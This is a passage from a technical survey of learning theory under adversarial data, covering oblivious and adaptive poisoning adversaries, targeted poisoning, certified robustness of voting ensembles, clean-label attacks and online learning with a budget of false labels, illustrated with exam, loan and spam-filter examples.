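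n · √(k·ln D / (2(m−k)))

The first bound falls to about ε when k is of order n²·ln D/ε². With this k, the second bound is of order n²·ln D/(ε√m), which falls to ε when m is of order n⁴(ln D)²/ε⁴. An oblivious adversary could then nearly reproduce each case, and at least one of these oblivious adversaries must be about as harmful as the adaptive one.

### Hiding the data

Both adversaries may know the target, the input distribution and the learning algorithm, so only the sample can be kept secret. Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping it private makes a learner little more robust than making it public. For example, the operator of a spam filter could publish all the honest reports before spammers decide which to falsify, and would need at most polynomially more data.

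The random choice of examples has to stay hidden until the adversary has finished. Suppose the filter trains on 1,000 of a million reports and η = 0.1. Spammers who knew which 1,000 it would use could falsify all of them with 1% of their budget.

A polynomial factor can still be large. Suppose a learner wants to know how many different inputs are possible, all equally likely, and the adversary may delete half the data. If there are a million possible inputs, 10,000 draws contain about 50 matching pairs, and the learner can estimate the total from how often such repeats occur. An oblivious adversary must delete half of the distribution, which only makes repeats more common. An adaptive adversary can delete the repeats themselves, which takes about 100 of its 5,000 deletions. The learner then sees 5,000 different inputs, as it would if there were a billion possible inputs. Blanc and Valiant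 prove that in such a case the adaptive adversary raises the number of examples required from n to n², up to logarithmic factors. For deletions, the power of n in their theorem must therefore be at least 2, and they have shown that 4 is enough.

Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found the first gap of this sort in a standard statistical problem, and they suggest secrecy as a partial defence against data poisoning. Their learner receives points in d dimensions from a Gaussian distribution with unit variance in every direction. It has to decide whether the distribution is centred at the origin or at a distance of at least α from it. With a corruption rate η below α, the numbers of samples needed are, up to logarithms:

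- against an oblivious adversary, max( √d/α², dη³/α⁴, min( d^(2/3)η^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dη/α² ) )
- against an adaptive adversary, max( √d/α², dη²/α⁴ )

For d = 10,000, α = 0.01 and η just below α, the sample size increases from about a million to about 100 million, or from n to n^(4/3).

The usual test adds up all the points and checks whether the sum is unusually long. Honest points from a centred distribution sum to a vector in a random direction. In high dimensions, that vector is almost certainly close to perpendicular to whatever direction an oblivious adversary chose for its points, so they barely change its length. An adaptive adversary can see the vector's direction and align its points with or against it. Canonne and colleagues show that the gap persists even if the adaptive adversary may only add points, so it comes from seeing the data and not from being able to delete points.

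Hiding the data from the adversary seems to help only when computing time is unlimited. The test that needs fewer samples against the oblivious adversary relies on a slow search. Canonne and colleagues also give a quadratic-time test that withstands the adaptive adversary with the 100 million samples in the example, and they prove that a broad class of efficient algorithms needs as many even against an oblivious one. Estimating the centre, rather than testing whether it is at the origin, takes the same order of samples against either adversary. Canonne and colleagues doubt that similar gaps exist in classification, because ERM works even under nasty noise.

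### When the gap is infinite

Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, constructed a problem that a learner cannot solve with any amount of data once the adversary can see the sample. The learner must estimate a distribution from a known class. Each distribution in the class puts most of its probability on the same uninformative point. It spreads a smaller share evenly over some finite set of numbers and puts a tiny share on a marker that identifies this set. A learner that sees the marker once knows the whole distribution.

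If the true set is enormous, an adaptive adversary can add a marker for a much smaller set that happens to contain every number in the sample. If the true set is the small one, the adversary adds the marker for the enormous one. Both sets are so large that the sample contains no repeats, so the learner sees two markers and a list of numbers that fits either set. An oblivious adversary cannot do this when the true set is enormous, because any small set chosen in advance would miss the numbers drawn later. A 2023 theorem guarantees that a learner can keep its error proportional to the budget here against any oblivious adversary that only adds examples, but no fixed multiple of the budget bounds the error against the adaptive one.

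This result is consistent with the subsampling theorem, whose sample size grows with ln D, because the adversary here has infinitely many examples to choose from. The equivalence for label noise also still holds, because D is 2 there even if the set of inputs is infinite. Lechner and colleagues call their own problem somewhat contrived.

### Random against chosen examples

Malicious noise amounts to adding examples, with a level of foresight between those of oblivious and adaptive noise. By the subsampling theorem, all three levels are equivalent when the adversary can only add examples. A nasty adversary can also delete honest examples of its choice, and more data does not always make up for the deletions.

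With unlimited computing time the difference is modest, since ERM's guaranteed error under nasty noise is at most twice that under malicious noise. Blanc and colleagues (2025) therefore compared the two models for efficient learners, which run in polynomial time. They can convert any efficient learner that handles malicious noise at rate η for every input distribution into one that handles nasty noise at the same rate, with the extra error of about η already described.

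Their proof treats the nasty adversary's removals and additions separately. Suppose an oblivious adversary removes every candidate who scored 6. The remaining candidates are a clean sample from a different distribution of scores, in which nobody scores 6, and the learner is guaranteed to work for any distribution. Its extra error comes from the removed candidates, because the sample contains none of them. Malicious noise already allows the added examples. Subsampling then extends the result to adversaries that see the data.

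That last step leaves the learner with too high a chance of failure, and the standard way to reduce it does not work here. With uncorrupted data, the learner can split the sample into k+1 pieces, train a hypothesis on each of k pieces and use the last piece to pick a good one. A nasty adversary sees all the pieces before it acts, so neither the hypotheses nor the test is independent. Blanc and colleagues show how to produce k hypotheses whose average error can still be bounded. If the original learner has expected error ε, the average exceeds ε by at most a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/k), except with probability δ. A randomised hypothesis that picks one of the k at random for each input has exactly this average error.

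Seeing the data first can make the adversary much stronger if the learner only has to succeed for one known distribution, such as uniformly random strings, because removing examples then produces a distribution that the learner's guarantee doesn't cover. Blanc and colleagues prove this assuming that one-way functions exist, as most of cryptography does. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under this assumption, for any ratio r, there is a class that an efficient learner can learn under malicious noise at some rate η, but no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy on it under nasty noise at rate η/r.

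Each target in this class hides a secret key. On one part of the inputs, the labels give a long codeword of zeros and ones, with each bit repeated many times. On the other part, the labels come from a pseudorandom function, whose values no efficient algorithm can tell from coin tosses without the key. The learner can compute the key from the codeword and a short extra string. All codewords contain few ones, so the nasty adversary uses little of its budget to change all the ones to zeros, and the learner sees only zeros whatever the codeword was. The malicious adversary can only add contradictory records, and the learner treats any bit with such records as missing. The code tolerates a large share of missing bits, so the learner obtains a short list of possible codewords, tries every possible extra string with each, and tests the resulting keys on the other part of the inputs.

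This learner uses the contradictions as evidence, but many learners don't. Blanc and colleagues call an algorithm ICE, for "ignore contradictory examples", if its output stays the same when someone adds a pass and a fail for the same input. ERM is ICE if it breaks ties in a fixed way, because the pair adds exactly one mistake to every rule's total. An algorithm is also ICE if it uses the data only through averages of a function of the input multiplied by the label, written as +1 or −1, because the two examples cancel.

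For ICE algorithms, the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise differ by at most a factor of about two. Suppose a nasty adversary replaces 50 of 1,000 records. An adversary that may only add records can achieve the same effect with 100 additions. Fifty of them contradict the records the nasty adversary would have removed, so the algorithm ignores both, and the other 50 are the replacements. An efficient ICE algorithm that tolerates malicious noise at rate η therefore yields an efficient learner that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below about η/2, for the same distribution and with almost the same error. The factor of two cannot be improved in general, again if one-way functions exist.

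The class with the hidden key is artificial, and Blanc and colleagues leave open whether paying attention to contradictions helps a learner on any natural class.

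## When the adversary aims at a single prediction

The adversaries so far have tried to raise a learner's error over all inputs. A loan applicant who can tamper with a bank's records only wants his own loan approved. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to motivate targeted poisoning, in which the adversary knows which input the learner will have to label.

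An honest sample and one test example come from the same distribution. The adversary sees both, including the test label, and may replace up to an η-fraction of the sample, as in nasty noise. It can therefore alter the sample differently for each test example. The learner trains on the altered sample without knowing the test input, and then labels the test input. Its error is the probability, over the honest sample and the test example, that some permitted change makes this prediction wrong.

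A small average error gives little protection against an adversary that targets a single prediction. Suppose that 20 rare occupations each account for 0.5% of applicants, that within an occupation either everyone repays or everyone defaults, and that the class can label the 20 occupations in every possible way. The adversary may change a fraction η = 1% of the records. If it tries to maximize the average error, it can make ERM wrong on at most about 2η, or 2%, of applicants. If it instead targets the next applicant, and that applicant has a rare occupation, it can falsify every record for that occupation and make ERM wrong. This leaves the 10% of applicants with rare occupations vulnerable.

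Other learners do only somewhat better. For this occupation, the adversary can show the learner all repayments or all defaults, whichever does more harm. If the truth is equally likely to be either, the learner is wrong at least half of the time, by a version of the two-target argument, so its error is at least 5%.

### When some rule makes no mistakes

Hanneke and colleagues generalise this example to nearly every class. They take d inputs that the class can label in every way, where d is the VC dimension, and give all but one of them a probability of η/2. The adversary can then attack any one of these d−1 rare inputs with about half of its budget. This gives a lower bound of dη/32, as long as that value is below 1%. The bound also holds for randomised learners.

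Hanneke and colleagues match this rate with a deterministic learner that splits the sample into about 7ηn groups, trains a hypothesis on each, and takes a majority vote. With a million examples, d = 10 and η = 0.01%, the adversary can change 100 examples, and the learner makes 700 groups of about 1,430 examples. It runs the one-inclusion graph algorithm on each group. That algorithm's expected error on m unchanged examples is at most d/(m+1), which is about 0.7% here.

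The adversary can spoil at most 100 of the 700 votes, because each changed example belongs to only one group. A wrong majority takes 350 votes, so at least 250 groups must have been wrong about the test input before any tampering. On average only 0.7% of the groups are wrong, so by Markov's inequality the probability that at least 250 are wrong is at most 2%. The published proof gives a looser bound of 42dη, or 4.2% here. Larger groups would make each hypothesis more accurate, but there would be fewer votes, so the adversary could spoil a larger share of them.

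The optimal error is therefore of order dη, although the constants 1/32 and 42 are far apart. Collecting more data does not reduce this error if the adversary's share of the data stays the same. Ji Gao and colleagues had shown in 2021 that the error vanishes only if that share shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

### When honest labels disagree

OPT is measured here on honest examples, but it can still be above zero because applicants with identical files may differ in whether they repay. A learner's excess error is its error minus OPT.

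Suppose all applicants look the same to the bank and half of them repay, so OPT is one half. The bank predicts whatever the majority of its records show, and η is again 0.01%. With a million records, the number of repayments has a standard deviation of 500, and the adversary can change 100 records. This lets it reverse the majority in about 16% of samples, which raises the bank's error from 50% to about 58%. With a hundred million records, the standard deviation is 5,000 and the adversary can change 10,000 records. It can reverse the majority in about 95% of samples, and the bank's error is about 98%. More data increases the error because the adversary's budget grows in proportion to n, while the majority's typical lead grows only like √n.

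Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has this weakness. Suppose a learner predicts repayment if all the records show repayments, and default if they all show defaults. (Otherwise it is wrong in one of these cases without any tampering.) As the honest repayment rate rises from 0 to 1, the probability that the learner predicts repayment rises continuously from 0 to 1, so at some rate q it is exactly one half. A theorem of Michel Talagrand then implies that, at rate q, the adversary can get the answer it wants from all but a 1/n share of samples of size n by changing at most √(n·ln(2n)) records. For a million records this is about 3,800, or 0.38%.

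The adversary can also make the problem look easier than this. If q is at most one half, it can pick an honest repayment rate of q − η′ and use a further η′ of its budget to raise the rate in the records back to q. OPT is then at most 1/2 − η′, but the learner's error is still close to 1.

A deterministic learner can still be useful when OPT is small. With a different learner inside each group, the vote's error is at most a constant times OPT plus a term of order dη. Because of the balanced case, no deterministic learner can guarantee a bound of this form with a constant below 2.

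### Choosing the answer at random

Randomised hypotheses can at best halve the worst average error under label noise, but randomness helps much more against a targeted adversary. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that the best excess error for randomised learners is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

The bank with identical applicants can reach this rate by drawing about 1/η records at random and following their majority. At η = 0.01%, it draws about 10,000 records, of which the adversary has altered one on average. A single record decides the majority in about 0.8% of draws, so the bank's error is about 51%, however many records it has. If slightly more than half of the applicants repay, a sample of 10,000 may show the wrong majority, but this adds at most about 0.2 percentage points to the error.

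The same method doesn't work for every class, because altering a few examples in a small sample can completely change an ordinary learner's output. Chornomaz and colleagues instead pick a rule at random, favouring those that fit well. The probability of picking a rule is proportional to e^(−tL), where L is the share of labels it disagrees with, t = √(ln m/η) and m is the number of rules.

In the exam with eleven possible pass marks and η = 0.01%, t is about 155. A mark that disagrees with one percentage point more of the labels than another is about a fifth as likely to be picked. The adversary can move each L by at most 0.0001, which changes the probability of each mark by a factor of at most e^0.031. It can therefore shift the probability of any prediction by at most about 3.1 percentage points. Picking at random, instead of always taking the best-fitting mark, adds at most (ln m)/t, or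 about 1.5 points, to the error. With enough data, the learner's total excess error is below 5 points. A larger t would favour the best marks more strongly but would also give the adversary more influence.

If the class is infinite, the learner first draws a small subsample, of order √(d/η) examples, and keeps one rule for each way the class can label those inputs. The subsample is so small that it usually contains no altered example, and the resulting list almost always includes a rule close to the best one. The learner then picks a rule from the list as before, using the rest of the data.

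The proved upper bound on the excess error is 36·√(dη)·ln(e/(dη)), which is below one half only when dη is less than about one in a million. With d = 10 and η = 10⁻⁹, it is about 7%. The lower bound is √(dη)/36, so the theorem determines how the error grows with d and η but gives little information about its actual size.

### Why the square root is unavoidable

For the lower bound, let F(p) be the probability that a given learner for the bank's problem predicts repayment when the honest repayment rate is p. At η = 0.01%, √η is 1%. If F is not close to 0 at p = 49% and close to 1 at p = 51%, the learner has an excess error of order √η without any tampering. To avoid that error, F has to rise by nearly 1 over an interval two percentage points wide. If we divide that interval into 100 steps of width 2η, F rises by about 0.01 or more in at least one of them.

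The adversary sets the honest rate to the middle of that step. If the test applicant will repay, it moves the rate in the records to the lower end of the step, and if he will default, it moves the rate to the upper end. Either change requires altering only an η-fraction of the records. The learner's excess error is then at least about half a percentage point, which is of order √η.

With d equally common types of applicant, the adversary concentrates its changes on records of the type to be tested. These make up 1/d of all records, so the adversary can alter a fraction dη of them, which gives √(dη). The proof draws the repayment rates of the d types independently at random, so the learner cannot infer one rate from the others.

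Chornomaz and colleagues also show that the adversary gains nothing from seeing the learner's random bits. The learner draws a single number r between 0 and 1, and predicts repayment if r is at most the probability with which it would have predicted repayment. Suppose tampering can lower this probability from 60% to 58%, but no lower. An adversary that cannot see r does best by lowering it to 58%, which makes the learner wrongly predict a default whenever r is above 0.58. An adversary that sees r succeeds in the same cases.

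The attack on deterministic learners does not apply here, even though the learner is deterministic once r is known. That attack requires an honest repayment rate at which the learner is evenly balanced. This rate depends on r, and the adversary has to fix the distribution before the learner draws r.

### Predictions with a certificate

A vote between separately trained models also shows how much tampering a given prediction can withstand. Suppose a learner divides its training examples into 1,001 groups and trains one model on each, and for one applicant 701 models predict repayment and 300 predict default. Changing one label affects only one model, so it changes at most one vote. After 200 flips, repayment still leads by at least 501 to 500, while 201 flips might reverse the result. The learner can therefore report "repayment, safe up to 200 flipped labels". In general, the number of flips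 a prediction can withstand is half the winner's lead, rounded down, with a small correction for ties.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calls the largest number of label flips that cannot change a prediction its certified radius. The count from the vote is a lower bound on this radius. The learner has to assign examples to groups without looking at their labels, because otherwise one flip could move examples between groups and affect many votes. If only labels can be false, every model can also learn from the full set of inputs.

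Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi developed this method for image classifiers. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,000 groups give a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 flips on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 labelled training images. Half of the test images therefore have a correct prediction that no set of 392 flipped labels, about 0.8% of the training labels, can change.

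With k groups, the certificate cannot exceed k/2 flips, so strong certificates seem to require many groups, which is a problem when labels are scarce. Gosch and colleagues tested the method on Cora-ML, a network of research papers that a model has to sort into seven subjects. Splitting the labels into 281 groups leaves an average of four per group, fewer than the number of subjects. Even with only 80 groups, accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single model trained on all the labels. They address this by having each model label more papers and train on those labels too. The certificate still holds because each model depends only on the original labels in its own group.

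The vote count assumes the worst case, in which a single flip is enough to change a model's vote. Suppose there are eleven models and nine predict repayment. The count certifies the prediction against three flips, because a fourth might reverse it. But if changing any of those nine votes takes at least 60 flips, the adversary needs at least 240, and the prediction is safe up to 239. Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute exactly how many flips it takes to change each vote when the models are idealised, infinitely wide neural networks. On CIFAR-10, ten groups with this information withstood up to 26.5% more flips at the median than 1,000 groups without it.

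A certificate of this kind guarantees only that the prediction would not change. A learner that approves every loan has a perfect certificate for every prediction. Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues therefore proposed in 2022 that a learner should certify correctness. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2025) describes the output as a label and a number k. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the target function belongs to the class and at most k training examples are corrupt.

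In the exam, suppose there are 100 records for each score from 1 to 10, and all of them fit a pass mark of 6. Any pass mark above 6 contradicts at least 100 records, so the prediction that a 6 passes is correct if at most 99 records are false. A 9 fails only if the pass mark is above 9, which contradicts at least 400 records, so the prediction that a 9 passes is correct even if 399 records are false. The certificate tolerates the fewest false records for scores next to the pass mark.

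If two rules fit the data perfectly but disagree about an input, the learner has to abstain there. With a very flexible class, this happens at every input that is missing from the sample. Blum and Saless also make the guarantee depend on the complexity of the target. Suppose nobody scored 8, the records show passes at 6, 7, 9 and 10 and fails below 6, and any rule is possible. A rule that passes an 8 can switch between pass and fail just once, while one that fails an 8 has to switch at least three times. The learner can guarantee that a pass is correct if the records are uncorrupted and the true rule switches fewer than three times.

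### Attacks that use only correct labels

An adversary can sometimes force a mistake at a chosen test input without using any false labels. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) analyses an adversary that knows the test input and adds as many examples as it likes, all labelled by the target. These examples cannot spoil ERM's average error, because any rule that fits the enlarged sample also fits the original one.

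Suppose each rule gives label 1 to a single interval of the line from 0 to 1 and label 0 to everything else, and the target gives label 0 everywhere. One form of ERM returns the longest interval that contains no example labelled 0. With 999 honest examples spread uniformly at random, the longest gap between them covers about 0.75% of the line, so this learner's average error is about 0.75%. But the adversary can make it err on any test input missing from the sample, by placing correctly labelled examples in the other gaps until the gap around that input is the longest.

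If ERM instead returns the shortest interval that fits the data, extra correct labels can never cause a new mistake. Both learners are ERM, so the outcome depends on how ERM chooses among rules that fit equally well. Blum and colleagues find a safe learner for every class of VC dimension 1, but prove that none exists for linear classifiers in two or more dimensions.

Their proof in three dimensions places the inputs on a sphere. The target's boundary is a plane that cuts the sphere in a circle, and all the honest examples lie on that circle with label 1. To attack a test point on the circle, the adversary draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at that point, and adds examples from the second circle with label 0. These labels are correct, but the data would look the same if the second circle were the true boundary and the honest examples lay there. The test point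 would then have label 0, so the learner has to guess its label.

Learning becomes possible again if the number of added examples is limited. If the adversary can add at most t examples, a vote over 10t + 1 groups needs about dt/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, to leave at most an ε share of inputs open to attack. When t is an η-fraction of the sample, that share is again about dη. For some classes no learner can do better, even though every label is correct.

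Adding correctly labeled examples can increase a learner's error even when the adversary doesn't know the test input. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) let an adversary see n examples from a distribution and add correctly labeled examples of its choice, then measure the error on a fresh input from the same distribution. They show that the one-inclusion graph algorithm can have an expected error of 1/4 on a class of VC dimension 1, however large n is.

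To predict the label of a new input, the one-inclusion graph algorithm lists every way the class can label the n training inputs and the new input together. It links two labellings if they differ on exactly one input, and directs each link so that the largest number of links leaving any labelling is as small as possible. If both labels for the new input are consistent with the data, a link joins the two corresponding labellings, and the algorithm predicts the label in the one the link points to. For a class of VC dimension d, at most d links leave any labelling. This keeps the algorithm's error low on honest data, because the new input is equally likely to be any of the n+1 inputs.

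The construction has 2n ordinary inputs, each with a partner that never occurs in honest data. Each pair has a rule that gives label 1 to both members and 0 to everything else. The target gives label 0 to everything. With n = 1,000 and no examples added by the adversary, about 600 rules differ from the target on exactly one training example, so the target's labelling has about 600 links in addition to the link for the new input. At most one of these links may point away from the target's labelling, and it is rarely the link for the new input. The average error is about 0.1%.

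The adversary now adds the partner of every input in the sample, correctly labelled 0. The rules for those pairs differ from the target in at least two places, so their links disappear. Only the link for the new input remains, and its two directions are equally good by the algorithm's criterion. If the algorithm chooses between them at random, it is wrong half the time on every input it hasn't seen. Unseen inputs make up about 60% of the distribution, so the average error rises to about 30%.

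This is a failure of one algorithm, and the class remains easy to learn. A majority vote over all its rules makes no mistakes here, and the safe learner of Blum and colleagues also withstands the attack. ERM keeps its usual guarantee, an error of order d·ln(n/d)/n, no matter how many correct examples the adversary adds. The one-inclusion graph algorithm keeps its guarantee if the adversary must choose its additions before seeing the honest sample. Larsen and colleagues show that the known optimal learners based on voting can lose their advantage over ERM, a factor of about ln(n/d), after a constant number of additions. Training on a random part of a larger sample would not help, because it requires far more data than removing the logarithmic factor would save. Whether any learner can reach an error of order d/n against this adversary is open.

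## A budget of wrong labels in sequential prediction

So far the learner has trained once on a fixed sample and been tested afterwards, but in online learning it is tested as it trains. A spam filter, for example, sorts an email, a user reports whether it was spam, and the filter adjusts before the next email arrives. In each round of the formal model, the adversary presents an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary then reveals a label. A prediction that differs from the revealed label counts as a mistake, even if the revealed label is false.

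The inputs need not follow any distribution, so the noise budget is now a count, k. The adversary may choose any labels, as long as some rule in the class disagrees with at most k of them. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) calls such a sequence of examples k-realizable. Even a learner that knew the target could not avoid k mistakes, because it could not foresee which labels would be false. Theorists therefore study the learner's regret, the number of mistakes it makes minus the number the best rule makes. Regret is the online counterpart of excess error over OPT.

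### One hundred rounds with two opposite rules

Suppose the class contains only two rules, "everyone passes" and "everyone fails". The adversary can work out a deterministic learner's next prediction from the earlier rounds and reveal the opposite label. After 100 rounds the learner has made 100 mistakes. Exactly one of the two rules is wrong in each round, so their mistakes add up to 100, and the better rule has made at most 50. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses this argument to show that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than twice the best rule's mistakes. With a budget of k wrong labels, the adversary can do this for 2k+1 rounds, because two whole numbers that add up to 2k+1 cannot both exceed k.

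A learner that predicts by tossing a fair coin expects 50 mistakes in 100 rounds, whatever the labels are. No learner can guarantee fewer if the budget is 50, because the adversary can choose each label by coin toss. One label then usually comes up more often than the other, so the better constant rule is wrong about 46 times on average, and the learner's regret is about 4.

If the number of rounds is unlimited, a budget of 50 lets the adversary do slightly more damage. It keeps tossing coins until one rule has made exactly k mistakes and the other more than k, because one further toss could put both over the budget. Filmus and colleagues proved that this is the adversary's best strategy, and that the optimal randomised learner expects

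k + (k + ½) · C(2k, k) / 4^k

mistakes, where C(2k, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of 2k.

| Budget k | Deterministic learner | Randomised learner | Randomised learner's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 21 | 11.85 | 1.85 |
| 50 | 101 | 54.0 | 4.0 |
| 500 | 1,001 | 512.6 | 12.6 |

Randomisation can at best halve the number of mistakes. We can turn any randomised learner into a deterministic one by always giving the likelier of its two answers. Whenever the deterministic learner is wrong, the randomised one had at least an even chance of being wrong. Halving the mistakes can still make a useless predictor useful. Filmus and colleagues point out that a randomised learner that is wrong a quarter of the time may correspond to a deterministic learner that is wrong half the time, which is no better than guessing.

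### Littlestone dimension

With richer classes, the adversary can also exploit the learner's uncertainty about the target, even if every label is correct. Suppose scores run from 1 to 3 and the pass mark can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, where nobody reaches 4. The adversary starts with score 2 and chooses the next score based on the label it has just revealed.

| Label in round 1 | Label in round 2 | Pass mark that fits both |
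|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 1 passes | 1 |
| 2 passes | 1 fails | 2 |
| 2 fails | 3 passes | 3 |
| 2 fails | 3 fails | 4 |

The four rows are the paths through a tree with two levels of questions. Each path has a rule that fits it, so the adversary can contradict the learner in both rounds without a false label. The Littlestone dimension of a class, written d in this section, is the depth of the deepest tree in which all paths have the same length and each path has a rule in the class that fits it.

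Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that the best deterministic learner makes exactly d mistakes in the worst case when k = 0. His learner keeps the rules that fit all the labels so far and splits them by their answer for the new input. It predicts the answer of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. Every mistake lowers the dimension of the remaining rules by at least one. Otherwise both groups would have the same dimension as the rules before the split, and joining their two trees under the new input would make a tree one level deeper than that dimension allows.

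The eleven pass marks of the ten-point exam have Littlestone dimension 3, because a tree of depth 4 would need sixteen different rules. If scores and pass marks can be any real numbers, the dimension is infinite. The adversary can always ask about a score between the highest known fail and the lowest known pass, so the learner can be wrong in every round. Yet the VC dimension of this class is 1, so it is easy to learn from random examples.

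The exact Littlestone dimension of a class is rarely known. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, found it for rules that pass everyone who scores between two cut-offs. With ten possible scores it is 5, and when there are many possible scores, doubling their number adds exactly two mistakes, one for each cut-off. The obvious learner predicts a fail for everyone until it sees a pass, then runs a binary search for each cut-off. For about half of all score counts below 100,000, the adversary can force this learner to make one more mistake than the optimum.

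### The optimal number of mistakes

For a class of Littlestone dimension d and a budget of k, Filmus and colleagues proved that the optimal numbers of mistakes are

- deterministic: 2k + Θ(d) + O(√(kd))
- randomised: k + Θ(√(kd) + d)

Θ gives the size of a term up to a constant factor, while O gives only an upper limit. The randomised bound therefore determines the regret up to a constant factor for every k and d. In 1999, Peter Auer and Philip Long proved a bound for deterministic learners with a coefficient slightly above 2 on k, but its term in d grew without limit as that coefficient approached 2.

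In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) combine the two attacks above to prove a lower bound for deterministic learners. The adversary follows the tree for d−1 rounds, contradicting every prediction. At least two rules still fit all the labels and disagree about some input, so the adversary presents that input 2k+1 times, again contradicting every prediction. This forces 2k+d mistakes, or 23 for the eleven pass marks with k = 10.

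A counting argument limits how much more the adversary can force. If it could force D mistakes on every deterministic learner, there would be a tree of depth D with 2^D paths, each within k errors of one of the n rules. For D = 29 there are about 537 million paths, but at most about 402 million can be within ten errors of one of the eleven rules. The optimum for a deterministic learner on this exam is therefore at most 28. For a randomised learner, it lies between 12.85 and 16.6. The lower bound adds one expected mistake from two rounds of the tree to 11.85 from the game with two opposite rules, and the upper bound comes from a 1997 result by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues.

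Filmus and colleagues show that the adversary needs only about twice as many rounds as the mistakes it forces. No adversary can force them faster, because a learner that tosses a coin every round errs in half the rounds on average. A learner that does not know k can run a separate learner for every possible k and combine their predictions. If the optimal number of mistakes for the true k is M, this adds at most on the order of √(M·log M) mistakes.

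### Voting with weights

The optimal learners have to compute Littlestone dimensions, which is usually impractical. Littlestone and Warmuth gave a much simpler method. Every rule in the class starts with a weight of 1. The learner adds up the weights of the rules that predict each label and chooses the label with the larger total. After a mistake, it multiplies the weight of each rule that was wrong by a factor β below 1.

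Suppose β = ½, the true pass mark is 6, and the first candidate scores 6. The learner predicts a pass, but the adversary reveals a fail.

| Pass marks | Answer for a 6 | Total weight before | Total weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | pass | 6 | 3 |
| 7 to 11 | fail | 5 | 5 |

If the next candidate also scores 6, the learner predicts a fail by 5 to 3. The adversary reveals the correct label, a pass, and the learner halves the weights of marks 7 to 11. All eleven weights are then ½, so the correct label has cancelled the effect of the false one, but the learner has made two mistakes. A learner that discarded every rule at its first error would have eliminated the true mark in the first round.

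Each mistake reduces the total weight to at most three quarters of what it was, because at least half of it belonged to rules that were wrong. After M mistakes the total is at most n·(3/4)^M. The target has been wrong at most k times, so its own weight is at least (1/2)^k. Comparing the two gives

M ≤ (k + log₂ n) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41·(k + log₂ n)

For the eleven pass marks and k = 10, the bound is 32 mistakes, and the optimum is between 23 and 28. On actual sequences, the learner can make far fewer mistakes than the bound allows. Sauerwald's *Learning with Experts* gives a ten-round example in which the vote of three rules makes five mistakes and the best rule makes three, while the bound is eleven.

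The coefficient on k approaches 2 as β approaches 1, but the learner then takes longer to abandon bad rules. With eleven rules and k = 1,000, the learner is guaranteed to make at most 2,417 mistakes for β = ½ and at most 2,100 for β = 0.9.

The randomised version passes a candidate with probability equal to the share of the weight that favours a pass, which is 6/11 for the first candidate. It updates the weights in every round. Its expected number of mistakes is the sum, over the rounds, of the share of weight that was wrong, and the same comparison of weights shows that this is at most

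(k·ln(1/β) + ln n) / (1−β)

For β = 0.9, eleven rules and k = 1,000, this comes to about 1,078, roughly half the deterministic figure.

The optimal learner of Filmus and colleagues also tracks how many errors each rule has left. Take the two opposite rules with k = 1, and suppose the first label was a fail. "Everyone passes" has no errors left and "everyone fails" has one. If the next label is a pass, neither rule has any left, and the expected number of later mistakes is one half. If it is a fail, only "everyone fails" remains possible, and the adversary can still give one false label, which causes one more mistake. The learner predicts a pass for the next candidate with probability ¼, because the expected number of mistakes from this round on is then 1.25 for either label. Adding the half mistake from the first round gives 1.75, which matches the exact formula.

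A learner cannot keep a separate weight for every rule in an infinite class. *Agnostic Online Learning*, by Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, uses a finite set of voters instead. Each voter runs Littlestone's learner but reverses its prediction in up to d rounds fixed in advance. Over T rounds, the learner's regret is at most √(½·d·T·ln T), so the average regret per round tends to zero whenever d is finite. Later work removed the logarithm. The number of voters still grows like T^d, and methods that need less computation make more mistakes. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) analyses a learner that accesses the class only through an ERM subroutine, and its mistake bound is exponential in d + k.

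A proper learner, which may only use rules from the class, can do far worse than a vote, even when every label is correct. Suppose each rule passes exactly one candidate. Whichever rule a deterministic proper learner uses, the adversary can present the candidate that rule passes and reveal a fail, repeating this until only one rule remains. A learner not restricted to the class can fail everyone until it sees a pass, and so makes at most one mistake. Chase and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* that a learner that picks its rule from the class at random can keep its expected mistakes to order d·log T, and that for some classes it cannot do better.

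### When the adversary sees the coin

The halving requires the adversary to choose each label before seeing the learner's random prediction, as it must in the model of Filmus and colleagues. There it may know the learner's method and the probability of each answer. If the adversary sees the prediction first, it can always choose the opposite label, and randomising doesn't help. Over 100 rounds with two opposite rules, the randomised learner then makes 100 mistakes while the better rule makes at most 50. The regret is at least half a mistake per round, however long the game lasts. Ben-David and colleagues trace this observation to Thomas Cover in 1965.

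Knowing every earlier prediction does not help the adversary guess the next coin toss, because the weights depend only on the revealed labels. The analysis does assume that the adversary chooses each label before seeing the current toss. For a spam filter, this assumption fails if a spammer can check whether an email reached the inbox and then file a report on it.

The targeted adversary of the previous section gained nothing from seeing the learner's random bits, but it could not change the test label. In sequential prediction, the adversary sets the label that determines whether a prediction counts as a mistake.

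### Two different factors of two

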